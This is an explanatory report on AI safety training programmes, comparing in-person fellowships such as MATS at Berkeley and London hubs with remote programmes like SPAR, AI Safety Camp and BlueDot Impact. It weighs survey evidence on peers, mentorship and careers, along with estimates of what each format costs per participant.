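# In-Person Hubs and Shared Cohorts in AI Safety Training

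## How MATS works and where its fellows are based

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Many people who want to enter the field come from software, mathematics, physics or public policy and know nobody in it who could supervise them. Training programmes try to provide that supervision. Some bring participants to one city and give them desks in a shared office. Others are distributed programmes, whose participants work from many places and meet mainly online. Flights, rooms and offices cost money, and some good applicants cannot travel, so it matters how much of a programme's benefit comes from being in the same place.

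MATS is a research fellowship of the in-person kind. It places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, whom it calls mentors, for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work in Berkeley, California, or in London. It began in late 2021 as a programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, in collaboration with an organisation called AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, put $1,538,000 towards the third cohort, and its description of the grants already lists connecting participants with "in-person alignment research communities" among the programme's aims. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

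In spring 2025, MATS still stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and it ran twice a year in Berkeley, for ten weeks each time. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, and has become an independent charity with its co-founder Ryan Kidd as chief executive. Its participants are now called fellows, but were called "scholars" in its older reports. A cohort is the group of fellows who go through one round together.

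MATS cohorts have roughly doubled in size in under three years. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 63 fellows in the fifth round. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer's cohort, the largest to date. MATS then added an autumn cohort, which ended on 4 December 2026, as it moved to three rounds a year. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 people have taken part in total.

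### What a fellow receives

The next round, Winter 2027, runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 and requires 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total. MATS also covers travel to and from Berkeley or London, a desk, and two meals a day from Monday to Friday. It provides rooms in Berkeley and a housing stipend in London. Fellows also get a budget for compute, meaning paid use of the hardware and AI models that experiments need, of up to $8,000 a month for non-technical work and $16,000 a month for technical work.

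Each MATS fellow has at least one mentor and usually a research manager, a MATS staff member who meets with fellows regularly to keep their projects moving. Community managers look after fellows' welfare and organise socials and networking events. Outside researchers give seminars and workshops.

Admission is competitive, and mentors largely decide who gets in. Applicants choose among seven broad tracks, which range from experiments on AI models to policy and biosecurity. Within a track, they apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interview and rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process combines the two rankings. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023-24. Selection this strict would produce a strong set of peers wherever the fellows were based.

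### The main phase

The first 10 to 12 weeks of MATS are the main phase, which MATS calls its main program or Research Phase. Fellows spend the early weeks settling on a project. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, for example, mentors pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and assignments follow in the second week. Around the midpoint, fellows submit a written research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium that people from the wider field attend.

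Mentors meet fellows for at least an hour a week and answer questions on Slack in between. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offered half an hour every Monday and Thursday, while two or three hours a week is not unusual at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group in Berkeley. Rocket and colleagues found that the median fellow in winter 2023-24 communicated with a mentor for two hours a week. Some of this communication was remote, and one fellow praised the value of having a mentor in the room "(virtually)". Fellows in Berkeley are not always near their mentors, and MATS says that fellows who pick London often do so to work near theirs.

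Research managers supplement the support that mentors give fellows. MATS tried out the role in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Each week, a staff member asked every fellow about their progress, obstacles, compute needs and feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a report for him. MATS extended the arrangement to the following cohort, and research managers now meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. These meetings and reports don't require a shared building, although one may well make them easier.

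MATS (2026) describes the main phase as giving fellows a community of peers "who share an office, meals, and housing". Every week there are social events, such as game nights and hikes, and a session of lightning talks, where fellows explain their research informally to one another. Fellows with ARC work from ARC's own office instead, and MATS expects a typical ARC fellow to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

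### The extension phase

Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month at the Winter 2027 rate. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. More than 80% of applicants for the extension get in. MATS says that about 75% of all fellows go on to the extension, and estimates that it makes up around 60% of the total time fellows spend on the programme.

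So most of MATS, measured in fellow-months, takes place during the extension, when the rules about location are looser. MATS encourages extension fellows to work from Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., but lets them work remotely if their mentor agrees. Mentors usually meet them less often than before, there are fewer events, and fellows run their projects more independently.

The best figures on where extension fellows are based come from 2024, when the extension lasted four months. MATS reported that 45% of the 36 fellows were based at the LISA office in London, 11% were at FAR Labs in Berkeley, and 45% worked remotely (percentages are rounded). London was the usual hub partly because British immigration rules allowed longer stays than American ones. Of the fellows who signed up for LISA, 58% worked there regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% came rarely or never.

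If the 2024 split still held, a little over a quarter of all fellow time would now be remote. This is a rough guess, because MATS has since lengthened the extension and opened more office space of its own. Still, remote work is rare only in the main phase, not in MATS as a whole.

### Lighthaven, FAR Labs and LISA

MATS has used several hubs, meaning cities or shared offices where many AI safety researchers and organisations work.

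Lighthaven is a campus in Berkeley that Lightcone Infrastructure runs for conferences and residential programmes. Philippon (2025), in *Lighthaven*, dates its start to 2023. It is a renovated inn with six detached buildings, outdoor event space and a large library. Some MATS fellows lived there in summer 2023. The next cohort both lived and worked there, with their bedrooms, dining room and office all on one property, which they shared with Lightcone's staff and a few independent researchers.

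FAR Labs is a more ordinary shared office in downtown Berkeley, opened by the research organisation FAR AI in March 2023. FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023) describes about 30 members, most of them from four organisations, with private offices, hot desks, catering and a gym. MATS was a tenant by the end of 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), and membership later passed 40. By September 2026 MATS also had its own office in downtown Berkeley. According to MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026), the person in that job spends most of their working hours there.

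The London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA, opened in September 2023. It is a registered charity whose main project is a shared office for AI safety work, with desks open day and night, catered meals, meeting rooms and regular talks. LISA's *Job ad* lists Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, among the resident organisations. Several other training programmes, including ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal Research, also use the building, along with individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other institutions. An extension fellow at LISA therefore works alongside people at different career stages, only some of whom come from MATS.

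LISA's founders, including Fox and Brozowski, chose London because it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and because many capable people there would not or could not move to California. Two of the founders, Kidd and Christian Smith, also lead MATS. They may be biased in favour of hubs because they helped to build one, though that does not make MATS wrong about the value of hubs.

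### Who may attend remotely

MATS "strongly" encourages fellows to attend the main phase in person, saying that "a core part" of the experience comes from daily contact with the cohort and others in the field. Most fellows have attended in Berkeley. MATS sponsors J-1 (exchange visitor) visas for those who need one to come to the US. If a US visa proves difficult, MATS can probably offer a place in its London office instead, but it doesn't help with British visas.

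MATS offers remote places case by case. According to its general guidance, the decision depends mainly on whether the mentor is willing, and family and other obligations are good reasons to ask. The Winter 2027 announcement sounds stricter, reserving the option for "exceptional candidates". In winter 2023-24, only five of the 63 fellows took part entirely remotely.

This policy makes it hard to learn much by comparing remote fellows with the rest. Few fellows are remote, and they got their places because a mentor was open to the arrangement, their circumstances required it, or they were unusually good. Any gap between them and the Berkeley fellows could be a selection effect, caused by who joined each group rather than by what the programme did for them.

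### Four things inside "in person"

A fellow who spends twelve weeks in Berkeley gets at least four things that a programme could, in principle, supply separately.

One is having peers at a similar stage who are working on related problems at the same time and will talk about them. This requires a cohort, but the cohort can meet online, as it has at MATS. Before the winter 2023-24 main phase, the mentor Neel Nanda took 30 people through about a month of remote training, with reading groups, live research sessions and a lot of pair programming. It ended with a two-week research sprint, also in pairs. Ten of the 30 went on to the main phase, and the pairs who got in continued the projects they had begun remotely.

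Sharing an office with those peers adds unscheduled contact. Fox and colleagues give the examples of someone nearby who can help install a piece of machine-learning software, or who has ten minutes to look for holes in a new idea. A video call would work for either, but somebody has to decide that the question is worth a call. Fellows may also share an office with people outside their own cohort, as those at ARC and LISA do.

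Berkeley and London also have many AI safety researchers outside MATS, some of whom are future employers or collaborators. Rocket and colleagues say a large benefit of holding the two phases there is being able to connect fellows with these people easily. Their cohort had lunch at FAR Labs, dinner at another Berkeley research office called Constellation, and a career fair with 12 organisations. Kidd has argued that MATS should be compared with a junior researcher who wins some funding, moves to a hub and hopes that a mentor will answer emails. That researcher would also live near potential employers and collaborators, but without a cohort and perhaps without a desk.

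Housing and meals save fellows money and weeks of errands, which leaves more hours for research. A programme could provide these benefits by paying for rent and food in any town. In Berkeley, fellows also see more of one another because they live and eat together. The London housing stipend covers rent, but fellows there may not live near one another.

A distributed programme can give fellows peers, and with enough budget it could pay for their rent and food, but it cannot put everyone in the same office or city. If most of what fellows gain at MATS comes from their peers, and from mentors and research managers who can work remotely, a remote version should lose fairly little. It would lose much more if the gains come from working at neighbouring desks or having dinner together at Constellation.

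## The case that offices, peers and events supply much of the value

The case for hubs starts from a shortage of mentors' time, which Rocket and colleagues describe as MATS's "limiting constraint". The median fellow gets two hours of it a week, and in the other 38 can get stuck, choose the wrong experiment or misread a result. The strongest version of the claim is that the people nearby make those 38 hours far more productive. A researcher who drops in for lunch can warn a fellow that somebody has already tried their idea. Fellows also leave knowing people who may later hire them or start an organisation with them. MATS's mission includes connecting participants with "the broader ecosystem" of alignment organisations, labs and mentors.

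Most of the evidence comes from surveys that MATS ran on its own fellows and alumni.

### Peers and mentors

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. When asked to rate the value they got from each element of the programme, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of the value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

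These figures don't show that peers mattered more than mentors, because they combine two ratings, and mentorship could have had more first places and still come out behind. The gap is also only about seven people, if everyone answered the question. MATS noticed that the less valuable mentors were generally short of time or new to mentoring. A fellow has one or two mentors but dozens of peers, so a disappointing peer matters less than a disappointing mentor. The replies may also be biased, since alumni who had kept in touch with people from MATS were probably more likely to fill in its survey.

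The winter 2023-24 cohort gives a better idea of which element fellows valued most. Rocket and colleagues report that 38% of fellows found mentorship the most valuable, and that 50% of the others chose their peers. Half of the remaining 62% would be 31% of the cohort, but 15 of the 61 respondents did not call any element the most valuable, and it is unclear whether "the others" includes them.

| | Fellows | Share of all 61 respondents | Share of the 46 who named a top element |
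|---|---|---|---|
| Mentorship first | 23 | 38% | 50% |
| Peers first, counting half of all 38 others | 19 | 31% | 41% |
| Peers first, counting half of the 23 others who named something | 11 or 12 | 18–20% | 24–26% |

The middle row is more likely to be right, because 19 is exactly half of 38, while no whole number is half of 23. Mentorship comes first in either case, but its lead could be modest or about two to one. Fellows seem to have rated each element separately, so some may have given both mentorship and peers the top mark. If so, these figures understate the support for peers.

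Together, the two surveys are good evidence that the cohort is one of the two most valuable things MATS provides. They are weaker evidence that the office is valuable, because neither included a question about how valuable the same peers would have been over video calls.

### Collaborators, contacts and events

MATS also asked its alumni in 2024 what kinds of connections they had made. 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections on the list. 46% said that more introductions to collaborators would help them at that stage of their careers, and 39% wanted job recommendations.

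Rocket and colleagues asked fellows at the start and end of a single main phase how many AI safety professionals they would feel comfortable approaching for advice, and how many people they could ask to collaborate on a project. The median fellow gained five of each. A lack of collaborators was also among the career obstacles that shrank most during the programme.

Five new contacts in ten weeks is a useful gain for someone who arrived knowing few people, but it's hard to say how much of it came from being in Berkeley. The questions covered everyone a fellow knew, including other fellows, so some of the five may be from the same cohort. The answers were also rough guesses, and some fellows reported fewer contacts at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues think networking events contributed, because remote fellows reported smaller increases.

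The ratings of individual events support this case less strongly. The median fellow considered seminars, workshops and connections outside MATS each a small portion of the programme's value, and mentorship and the office each a significant portion. The best-rated networking event was EA Global: Bay Area, a conference for people involved in effective altruism, which is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. MATS doesn't run it, and someone in a remote programme could fly in for it.

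Two events that depended on Berkeley's offices disappointed some fellows. The FAR Labs lunch and, to a lesser extent, the Constellation dinner had too many fellows for the number of researchers who worked there. The dinner still scored about a point higher than the previous cohort's. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to holding it at Constellation instead of MATS's office, which drew more of Constellation's own members. Participants in two other programmes at Constellation may also have helped.

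A hub has a limited number of senior people with a free evening to host, and a large cohort can need more hosts than that. The shortage could easily be worse now that MATS cohorts are nearly twice as large, unless the number of willing hosts has grown as fast.

### The office itself

Rocket and colleagues found that the winter 2023-24 fellows, who both lived and worked at Lighthaven, rated it as no more important than alumni had rated MATS's earlier offices. If being together on one site is what helps, Lighthaven should have received especially high ratings.

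They caution that fellows were rating the office relative to the rest of the programme, which had probably improved too, and that many had never worked in an office before. Some mentors also found Lighthaven awkward for work. One had to meet fellows on a couch in a public area, and another was less productive there than at Constellation because of interruptions. A third liked it for informal conversation but called it "not great for work". There is no sign here of a large extra benefit from shared housing, though this doesn't prove that it adds nothing.

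ARENA, a five-week course in machine learning skills for AI safety work, asks about the office more directly. ARENA reports that the 26 people who completed the latest round at LISA, in May and June 2026, rated the value of being there at 9.4 out of 10 on average, and 21 of them gave it full marks. They rated the teaching lower, at 8.7. In the previous round, in January and February, ARENA recorded an average of 9.9 for LISA.

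Participants gave a different ranking when ARENA asked for the most valuable thing they had gained. In the summer round, 18 of the 26 mentioned skills and knowledge, and 12 mentioned personal connections. In the winter round, 14 of the 29 mentioned skills and knowledge, 12 mentioned connections, and 12 mentioned confidence. Some people named more than one. The near-perfect scores for LISA are hard to interpret because ARENA's logistics also scored 9.4, and participants had not taken the course anywhere else.

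The two rounds allow a rough comparison of living arrangements. In winter, ARENA housed everyone near LISA, and participants liked the chance to bond outside the course. Summer participants had a 40-minute commute and no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. Several thought living closer would have brought the cohort together, and four said crowding at LISA hurt their concentration. Average enjoyment was 8.8 out of 10 in summer, down from 9.7 in winter.

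Yet participants' ratings of their own skills rose by similar amounts in both rounds. The gain in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards, was 3.0 points in both summer and winter. For testing language models it was 3.6 points in summer and 3.4 in winter, and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, it was 2.7 and 3.3. The intake and some of the teaching material had changed, so this is weak evidence, but the better housing seems to have improved enjoyment more than learning.

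### What alumni credit for their careers

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a web page with no named author, reports the results. The page is part of *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a site that uses five cohorts of application data to recommend changes to MATS's admissions. The author had access to MATS's internal records and so was probably a staff member or contractor, but the page's conclusions are not necessarily MATS's official view.

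The analysis covers 106 respondents, from the fourth cohort onwards. They credited MATS with helping them in these ways:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections from MATS | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills top the table with 32 mentions, although the page's author concludes that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni named skills less often. That conclusion depends on adding the résumé, connections and references together, which gives 75 mentions. The answers total 126, more than the number of respondents, so that sum counts some people more than once.

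Even the combined figure would be weak evidence about the value of hubs. Having MATS on a résumé helps fellows regardless of where they worked, and mentors can write references remotely. Only the 24 mentions of professional connections, about a fifth of the total, directly concern the people fellows met, and some of those meetings may have happened online.

When MATS asked alumni in its 2024 survey how the programme had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could easily recognise. These answers also suggest that knowing the right people is only part of how MATS helps its alumni find work. They are compatible with the high ratings for peers, since peers can teach skills.

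Both surveys probably make MATS look better than it is. *MATS fellow selection* warns that the 2025 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating their answers as an upper bound.

### How working together could help

Alumni and office members describe several ways the people around them helped. Many of the most detailed accounts are testimonials that LISA collected from its own members and resident organisations, several of them around the end of 2023. LISA has good reason to publish the most favourable testimonials, so they are better evidence that these benefits can occur than that they are common.

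Newcomers can pick up how experienced researchers think. One respondent to the 2024 survey called getting a picture of the field "an osmosis process", and credited seminars, peers, other people's mentors and conversations at parties. Another said that absorbing experienced researchers' worldviews was the most valuable part of MATS, but that it happened mostly through mentorship. At LISA, ARENA found that participants learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. These conversations can save a newcomer from spending months on a question that specialists already consider a dead end. They are difficult to schedule because the newcomer doesn't yet know what to ask.

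Offices also help people find collaborators. Hoagy Cunningham, a former MATS fellow who went on to Anthropic, gave LISA the fullest example. In early 2023 he was doing independent research in the British Library, where he hardly spoke to anyone. That April he joined the London office that later became LISA, and conversations there led him to think about how neural networks store more concepts than they have neurons. He emailed his ideas to a researcher, who referred him to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey, who had already made progress in the same direction but had no time to continue, became Cunningham's mentor at MATS. Their work led to an early paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating out the concepts inside a model.

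Cunningham guesses that without the office he would have had about a 50% chance of getting into MATS and would probably have produced much weaker work. His story gives some support to both sides, since he got his topic and the confidence to pursue it from the office but found his mentor through an email.

Jobs sometimes come out of the same conversations. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, an AI safety company, told LISA that the company's first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had met in the office. By the end of ARENA's summer 2026 round, six of the 26 participants were in hiring processes, two of which came directly from being at ARENA and LISA. Another six had secured jobs before the course began. In the winter round, one hiring process came directly from being there. That makes three of 55 participants across the two rounds, which is a small share, though each course lasted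 only five weeks.

Sharing an office can also keep people working. Sohaib Imran, a researcher at Lancaster University, told LISA that having colleagues around gives him "a helpful illusion of accountability", and estimated that the office had raised his productivity by nearly 50%. An anonymous MATS fellow found LISA much better than working at home and somewhat better than another shared office, which suggests that being around other AI safety researchers mattered as well as having an office. The fellow also complained that LISA's high fees kept many people away.

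One ARENA participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to get through the material at all, more than learning it faster. On average, the summer participants estimated that the five-week course would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn unsupervised. That estimate compares the course only with studying alone, and an online course with teachers, deadlines and a regular programming partner might close much of the gap.

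Being surrounded by the field can also discourage people. One MATS alumnus said in the 2024 survey that the programme had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, and had slowed their involvement. Another called MATS extraordinarily good for them in every respect "except socially". They were only two people out of 72, but unhappy alumni were probably less likely to reply.

Finally, fellows may meet future co-founders. According to MATS, around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams, more than 30 in all. In the 2024 survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably would not have existed in any form without the programme, while a founder of Timaeus found the effect very hard to judge but guessed that MATS had brought Timaeus forward by more than a year. None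 of them said whether they were helped most by working near a future co-founder, by a mentor's research agenda or by a few months of paid time to work on an idea.

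## The case for remote and distributed programmes

MATS turns away most of its applicants, and others never apply because they can't leave a job, a family or a country for three months. Distributed programmes could train some of these people. If even a small share of them could do useful research, a programme with hundreds of cheap places might add more to the field than one with 120 expensive places, although each participant gets less. Participants can also try research before giving up a salary, and the programme can use mentors who would never move to Berkeley, including fairly junior ones who learn to supervise by doing it.

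### SPAR, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact

The closest remote equivalent of MATS is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. It pairs newcomers with mentors for three-month projects and doesn't require research experience. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week, at most about half the hours of a MATS fellow, and mentors choose to give between 2 and 10. SPAR's 2025 recruitment notice, *Mentor*, describes it as a volunteer programme, which helps explain its rapid growth.

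SPAR's spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. The previous autumn, SPAR offered just over 80 and expected to accept more than 200 people, so the spring round may well have had over 300 participants. Past participants have published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found jobs in AI safety. SPAR lists these successes but does not say how common they are.

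AI Safety Camp puts people into small online teams, each with a research lead who proposes the project. The early camps met in person, but the programme had moved online by the fourth. In early 2024 it had 130 participants working on 26 projects, with subjects ranging from the inner workings of AI models to copyright litigation. At the time, its organisers needed another $21,000 to have a chance of running even a minimal camp the next year, and warned that without funding the programme would probably end.

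BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale, teaching courses that mostly don't include supervised research. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. In the standard format, participants read for two or three hours a week and then join a two-hour live discussion with about eight peers and a facilitator.

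BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, though some of them would surely have done so anyway. Ang (2026) explains in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that BlueDot rejects more than half of the applicants to its introductory course and looks for people who are already applying for jobs, going to events or building things. This selection effect also makes MATS's career results hard to interpret.

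BlueDot has raised $71 million and given away $12.6 million of it in grants. Even if it had spent the rest on training, the cost would be less than $6,000 per person. The true figure is probably far lower, since BlueDot plans to more than double its staff over the next year and must still have money to pay for that. But this pays for only an introduction to the field, since a BlueDot course is less than a tenth as long as the main phase of MATS.

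### What AI Safety Camp pays for a new researcher

The most careful cost estimate for a distributed programme comes from a January 2024 impact assessment of AI Safety Camp, which paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for the work. Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all virtual. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. One was Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley.

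Holton and Yagudin also surveyed former participants. Four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all 249 participants if nobody else would have said the same. They estimated the true share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

The organisers proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. At a 5% to 10% success rate, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Holton and Yagudin's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 is narrower because it leaves out the best and worst combinations of budget and success rate. At the survey's 1.6% rate, each new researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500.

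The estimate is very rough. It counts anyone with at least one publication as a researcher, and Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of anyone's work. Yagudin and Arb's other director are alumni of the camp, though Holton, who led the investigation, is not. But the camp's budget is only $600 to $3,000 per participant, while MATS now pays each fellow $19,200 in stipend alone, so the camp could be much less effective per person than MATS and still be good value.

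Kidd replied on behalf of MATS that the two programmes serve different purposes. In his comments on Holton and Yagudin, he wrote that much of MATS's impact comes from speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway, so a count of new recruits would miss most of it. Some participants go through AI Safety Camp first and MATS later, so it is hard to tell which programme deserves the credit. He also objected to comparing the cost of training a researcher, about $40,000 in the assessment, with the roughly $80,000 needed to fund an existing one for a year. If the field lacks mentors, extra money cannot simply buy more of either.

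Holton agreed that the programmes complement each other and that their costs per researcher are not directly comparable. One of the camp's organisers went further and rejected the idea of a pipeline, because people move between programmes in no fixed order and a research lead one year may be a participant the next. These points don't refute the estimate for AI Safety Camp, but they mean it can't show that the camp is better value than MATS.

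### Visas, families and jobs

MATS reports that fellows who worked remotely during the spring 2024 extension mainly cited visas and personal reasons. At the time, foreign fellows could usually stay in the US for up to three months and in Britain for up to six. Some of the remote fellows already lived in the US and preferred to stay where they were rather than work in Berkeley, though they didn't say why.

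Between 30% and 50% of the 16 fellows who answered a separate career survey were also worried about visas and geography. They mentioned the shortage of jobs outside the San Francisco Bay Area and the lack of local researchers in countries such as India. Most of these respondents had spent the extension at LISA, so reaching one hub had not resolved their concerns.

These surveys probably understate the problem because everyone surveyed had already completed the main phase. They left out people who couldn't join MATS because of a visa refusal or a small child.

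MATS tries to widen access through the J-1 visa, its London office and a few places for remote participants. These measures should work well for someone who has three free months but whose nationality makes it hard to attend in the United States, provided they can enter Britain without MATS's help. They do much less for someone with a job, because MATS is full-time and even remote participants would usually have to quit or take long leave.

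Part-time online programmes have a clear advantage in reaching people who already have careers. In the discussion of Holton and Yagudin, the camp organiser said that the format lets established academics and software engineers try some AI safety research on the side. MATS has had trouble reaching senior people. In 2023 about 10% of its fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted that share to rise.

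BlueDot Impact reports that its first 3,500 students were spread across 110 countries, more than any single office could reach. Remote programmes do not exclude people for having the wrong visa, but many applicants still miss out because they compete for limited places with mentors. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, its most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications.

A former AI Safety Camp participant in the same discussion thought somebody should "catch ~80% of seriously interested people", because rejection discourages those who are unsure whether they belong. But they valued the camp mostly for its encouragement, which they imagined would work 20 times better in person. So the people who most need a welcoming programme may also lose the most when it moves online.

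### What being in one place costs

A remote fellow still needs a stipend, compute and a mentor, and probably a research manager. Bringing the fellow to Berkeley adds a room, meals, a desk and flights. MATS's published budget for Winter 2027 covers the largest of the remote fellow's costs, which allows a rough estimate of how much more productive an in-person fellow would have to be to justify the extra cost.

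The extras might come to $12,000 for the 12 weeks: $6,000 for a room, $3,000 for 120 meals, $2,000 for a desk and $1,000 for flights. These four figures are guesses. The stipend figure is MATS's own, and the compute figures are for a fellow who spends either nothing or the full monthly allowance.

| Cost per fellow over 12 weeks | No compute | Full non-technical allowance | Full technical allowance |
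|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $19,200 | $19,200 | $19,200 |
| Compute | $0 | $22,000 | $44,000 |
| Total for a remote fellow | $19,200 | $41,200 | $63,200 |
| Assumed extras in person | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Extra output needed to break even | 63% | 29% | 19% |

A room and a desk add proportionately little to the cost of a fellow who runs expensive experiments, but a great deal to the cost of one who mostly reads and writes. If Sohaib Imran's guess that LISA raised his productivity by nearly 50% is right, a gain of that size would justify the cost in the second and third columns but not in the first. Including the salaries of research managers, whom both versions need, would lower all three break-even figures somewhat.

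For a cohort of 120, the extras would total $1.44 million. That would pay for 75 more remote fellows who used no compute, or about 23 who used the full technical allowance.

Remote programmes could save more by paying lower stipends in cheaper places. The camp organiser accepted that a stipend with MATS's support was better than the money alone, but was less sure how MATS compares with funding researchers in places cheaper than London or the Bay Area. If a programme halved the stipend for these researchers, a remote fellow with no compute would cost $9,600, against $31,200 in person. The in-person fellow would then have to be more than three times as productive to justify the cost. With the full technical allowance, the in-person fellow would need to be only 40% more productive, up from 19% if the remote stipend were not halved.

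### When mentors are scarcer than money

The table is based on the assumption that money saved on rooms can fund more fellows. Kidd thinks it mostly can't, because mentorship limits the field more than funding does. He told Holton and Yagudin that giving all of MATS's money to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports independent researchers, would achieve substantially less than spending it on MATS.

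Suppose that the available mentors can supervise at most 120 fellows. Going remote would save MATS $1.44 million but would not allow it to train any more fellows. If working together made each fellow only 10% more productive, well short of the break-even point in any column above, going remote would lose the equivalent of 12 fellows' work. By staying in person, MATS would in effect be paying $120,000 for each fellow's worth of work. That is expensive, but it could still be worthwhile if the money had no better use.

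Defenders of distributed programmes can reply that the number of mentors isn't fixed. AI Safety Camp sets a lower bar for research leads than MATS does for mentors, and its organiser says this lets the camp expand. SPAR looks for mentors with about the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Some of these leads and mentors are learning to lead a project while their team learns to do research, which the camp organiser admitted could cause problems.

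Kidd's own reply supports this argument. He wrote that the field is short of people who can plan and lead useful projects, and that several MATS alumni credit AI Safety Camp and SPAR with helping them become research leads. If so, distributed programmes help train the mentors that in-person programmes will need later.

However, MATS, which is in person, could lower its bar for mentors, and SPAR, which is online, could raise its own, without either changing format. Some MATS mentors already work remotely with fellows in Berkeley. Remote work adds access to people who can spare only two hours a week, and to newcomers who live far from them.

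### Whether hubs narrow opinions and careers

Another risk of putting much of a small field in one city is that people who share offices, housing and friends will come to hold the same assumptions and want jobs at the same few companies.

MATS answered an early form of this worry in 2023, when critics said training programmes were filling the field with people who deferred too much to experts. It said that fellows spend far more time with one another than with their mentors, and that several had switched mentors when their interests changed. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without having to agree. Each fellow's research plan also had to explain which danger the work addressed and how it would help.

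Fellows on the same stream generally shared an office room, so MATS tried to split them up in housing and discussion groups to widen their views. This probably exposed fellows to different research agendas, but it could do less to challenge assumptions that the whole cohort shared, since fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities.

A participant in Warsaw or Buenos Aires keeps colleagues and friends outside hub communities such as Berkeley's, and they may raise objections that nobody there would. BlueDot also supports local groups. Its blog describes a $4,800 grant for meetups across Poland, which have drawn hundreds of people, and $4,200 to run one of its project courses in Buenos Aires. AI Safety Camp's copyright project suggests that a lower bar for research leads also lets in some unusual ideas.

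Remote programmes don't guarantee a variety of opinions, though. Thousands of BlueDot's participants have worked through the same syllabus, and BlueDot sends people elsewhere if they mainly want to study fairness or the broader social effects of current AI. A shared syllabus could narrow opinions about as much as spending time together in person. To find out, someone would have to survey participants' beliefs before and after each kind of programme.

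There is more evidence for the worry about careers. When MATS asked the winter 2023-24 fellows which organisations they would like to see at the career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A critic who worked in AI policy suspected that most fellows could do more good elsewhere. The critic argued that MATS had shaped these preferences by choosing mentors and fellows who favoured the kinds of research these companies do. The critic also pointed out that another fellowship, ERA, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and related technical work.

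MATS replied that it had approached 25 governance researchers about mentoring and would take more if it could find them. It also said that only 3.7% of the alumni it surveyed were working on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Mentors had rated the median fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10. Another critic was not reassured by this, because many of those mentors worked at or closely with the companies in question.

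Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and said he was obviously biased, defended the fellows' choices. He argued that some safety research requires direct access to the most advanced models, and that it is extremely important for whichever company builds human-level AI to have an excellent alignment team. He was also sceptical of inexperienced researchers starting their own organisations.

Most fellows in the spring 2024 extension hoped to join one of the leading AI companies. But about five months after it ended, MATS could find no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and had done so.

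The critics pointed to who MATS selected and who taught them, so a remote programme with the same mentors would presumably steer people the same way. SPAR has mentors from Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks. BlueDot Impact advertises that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community.

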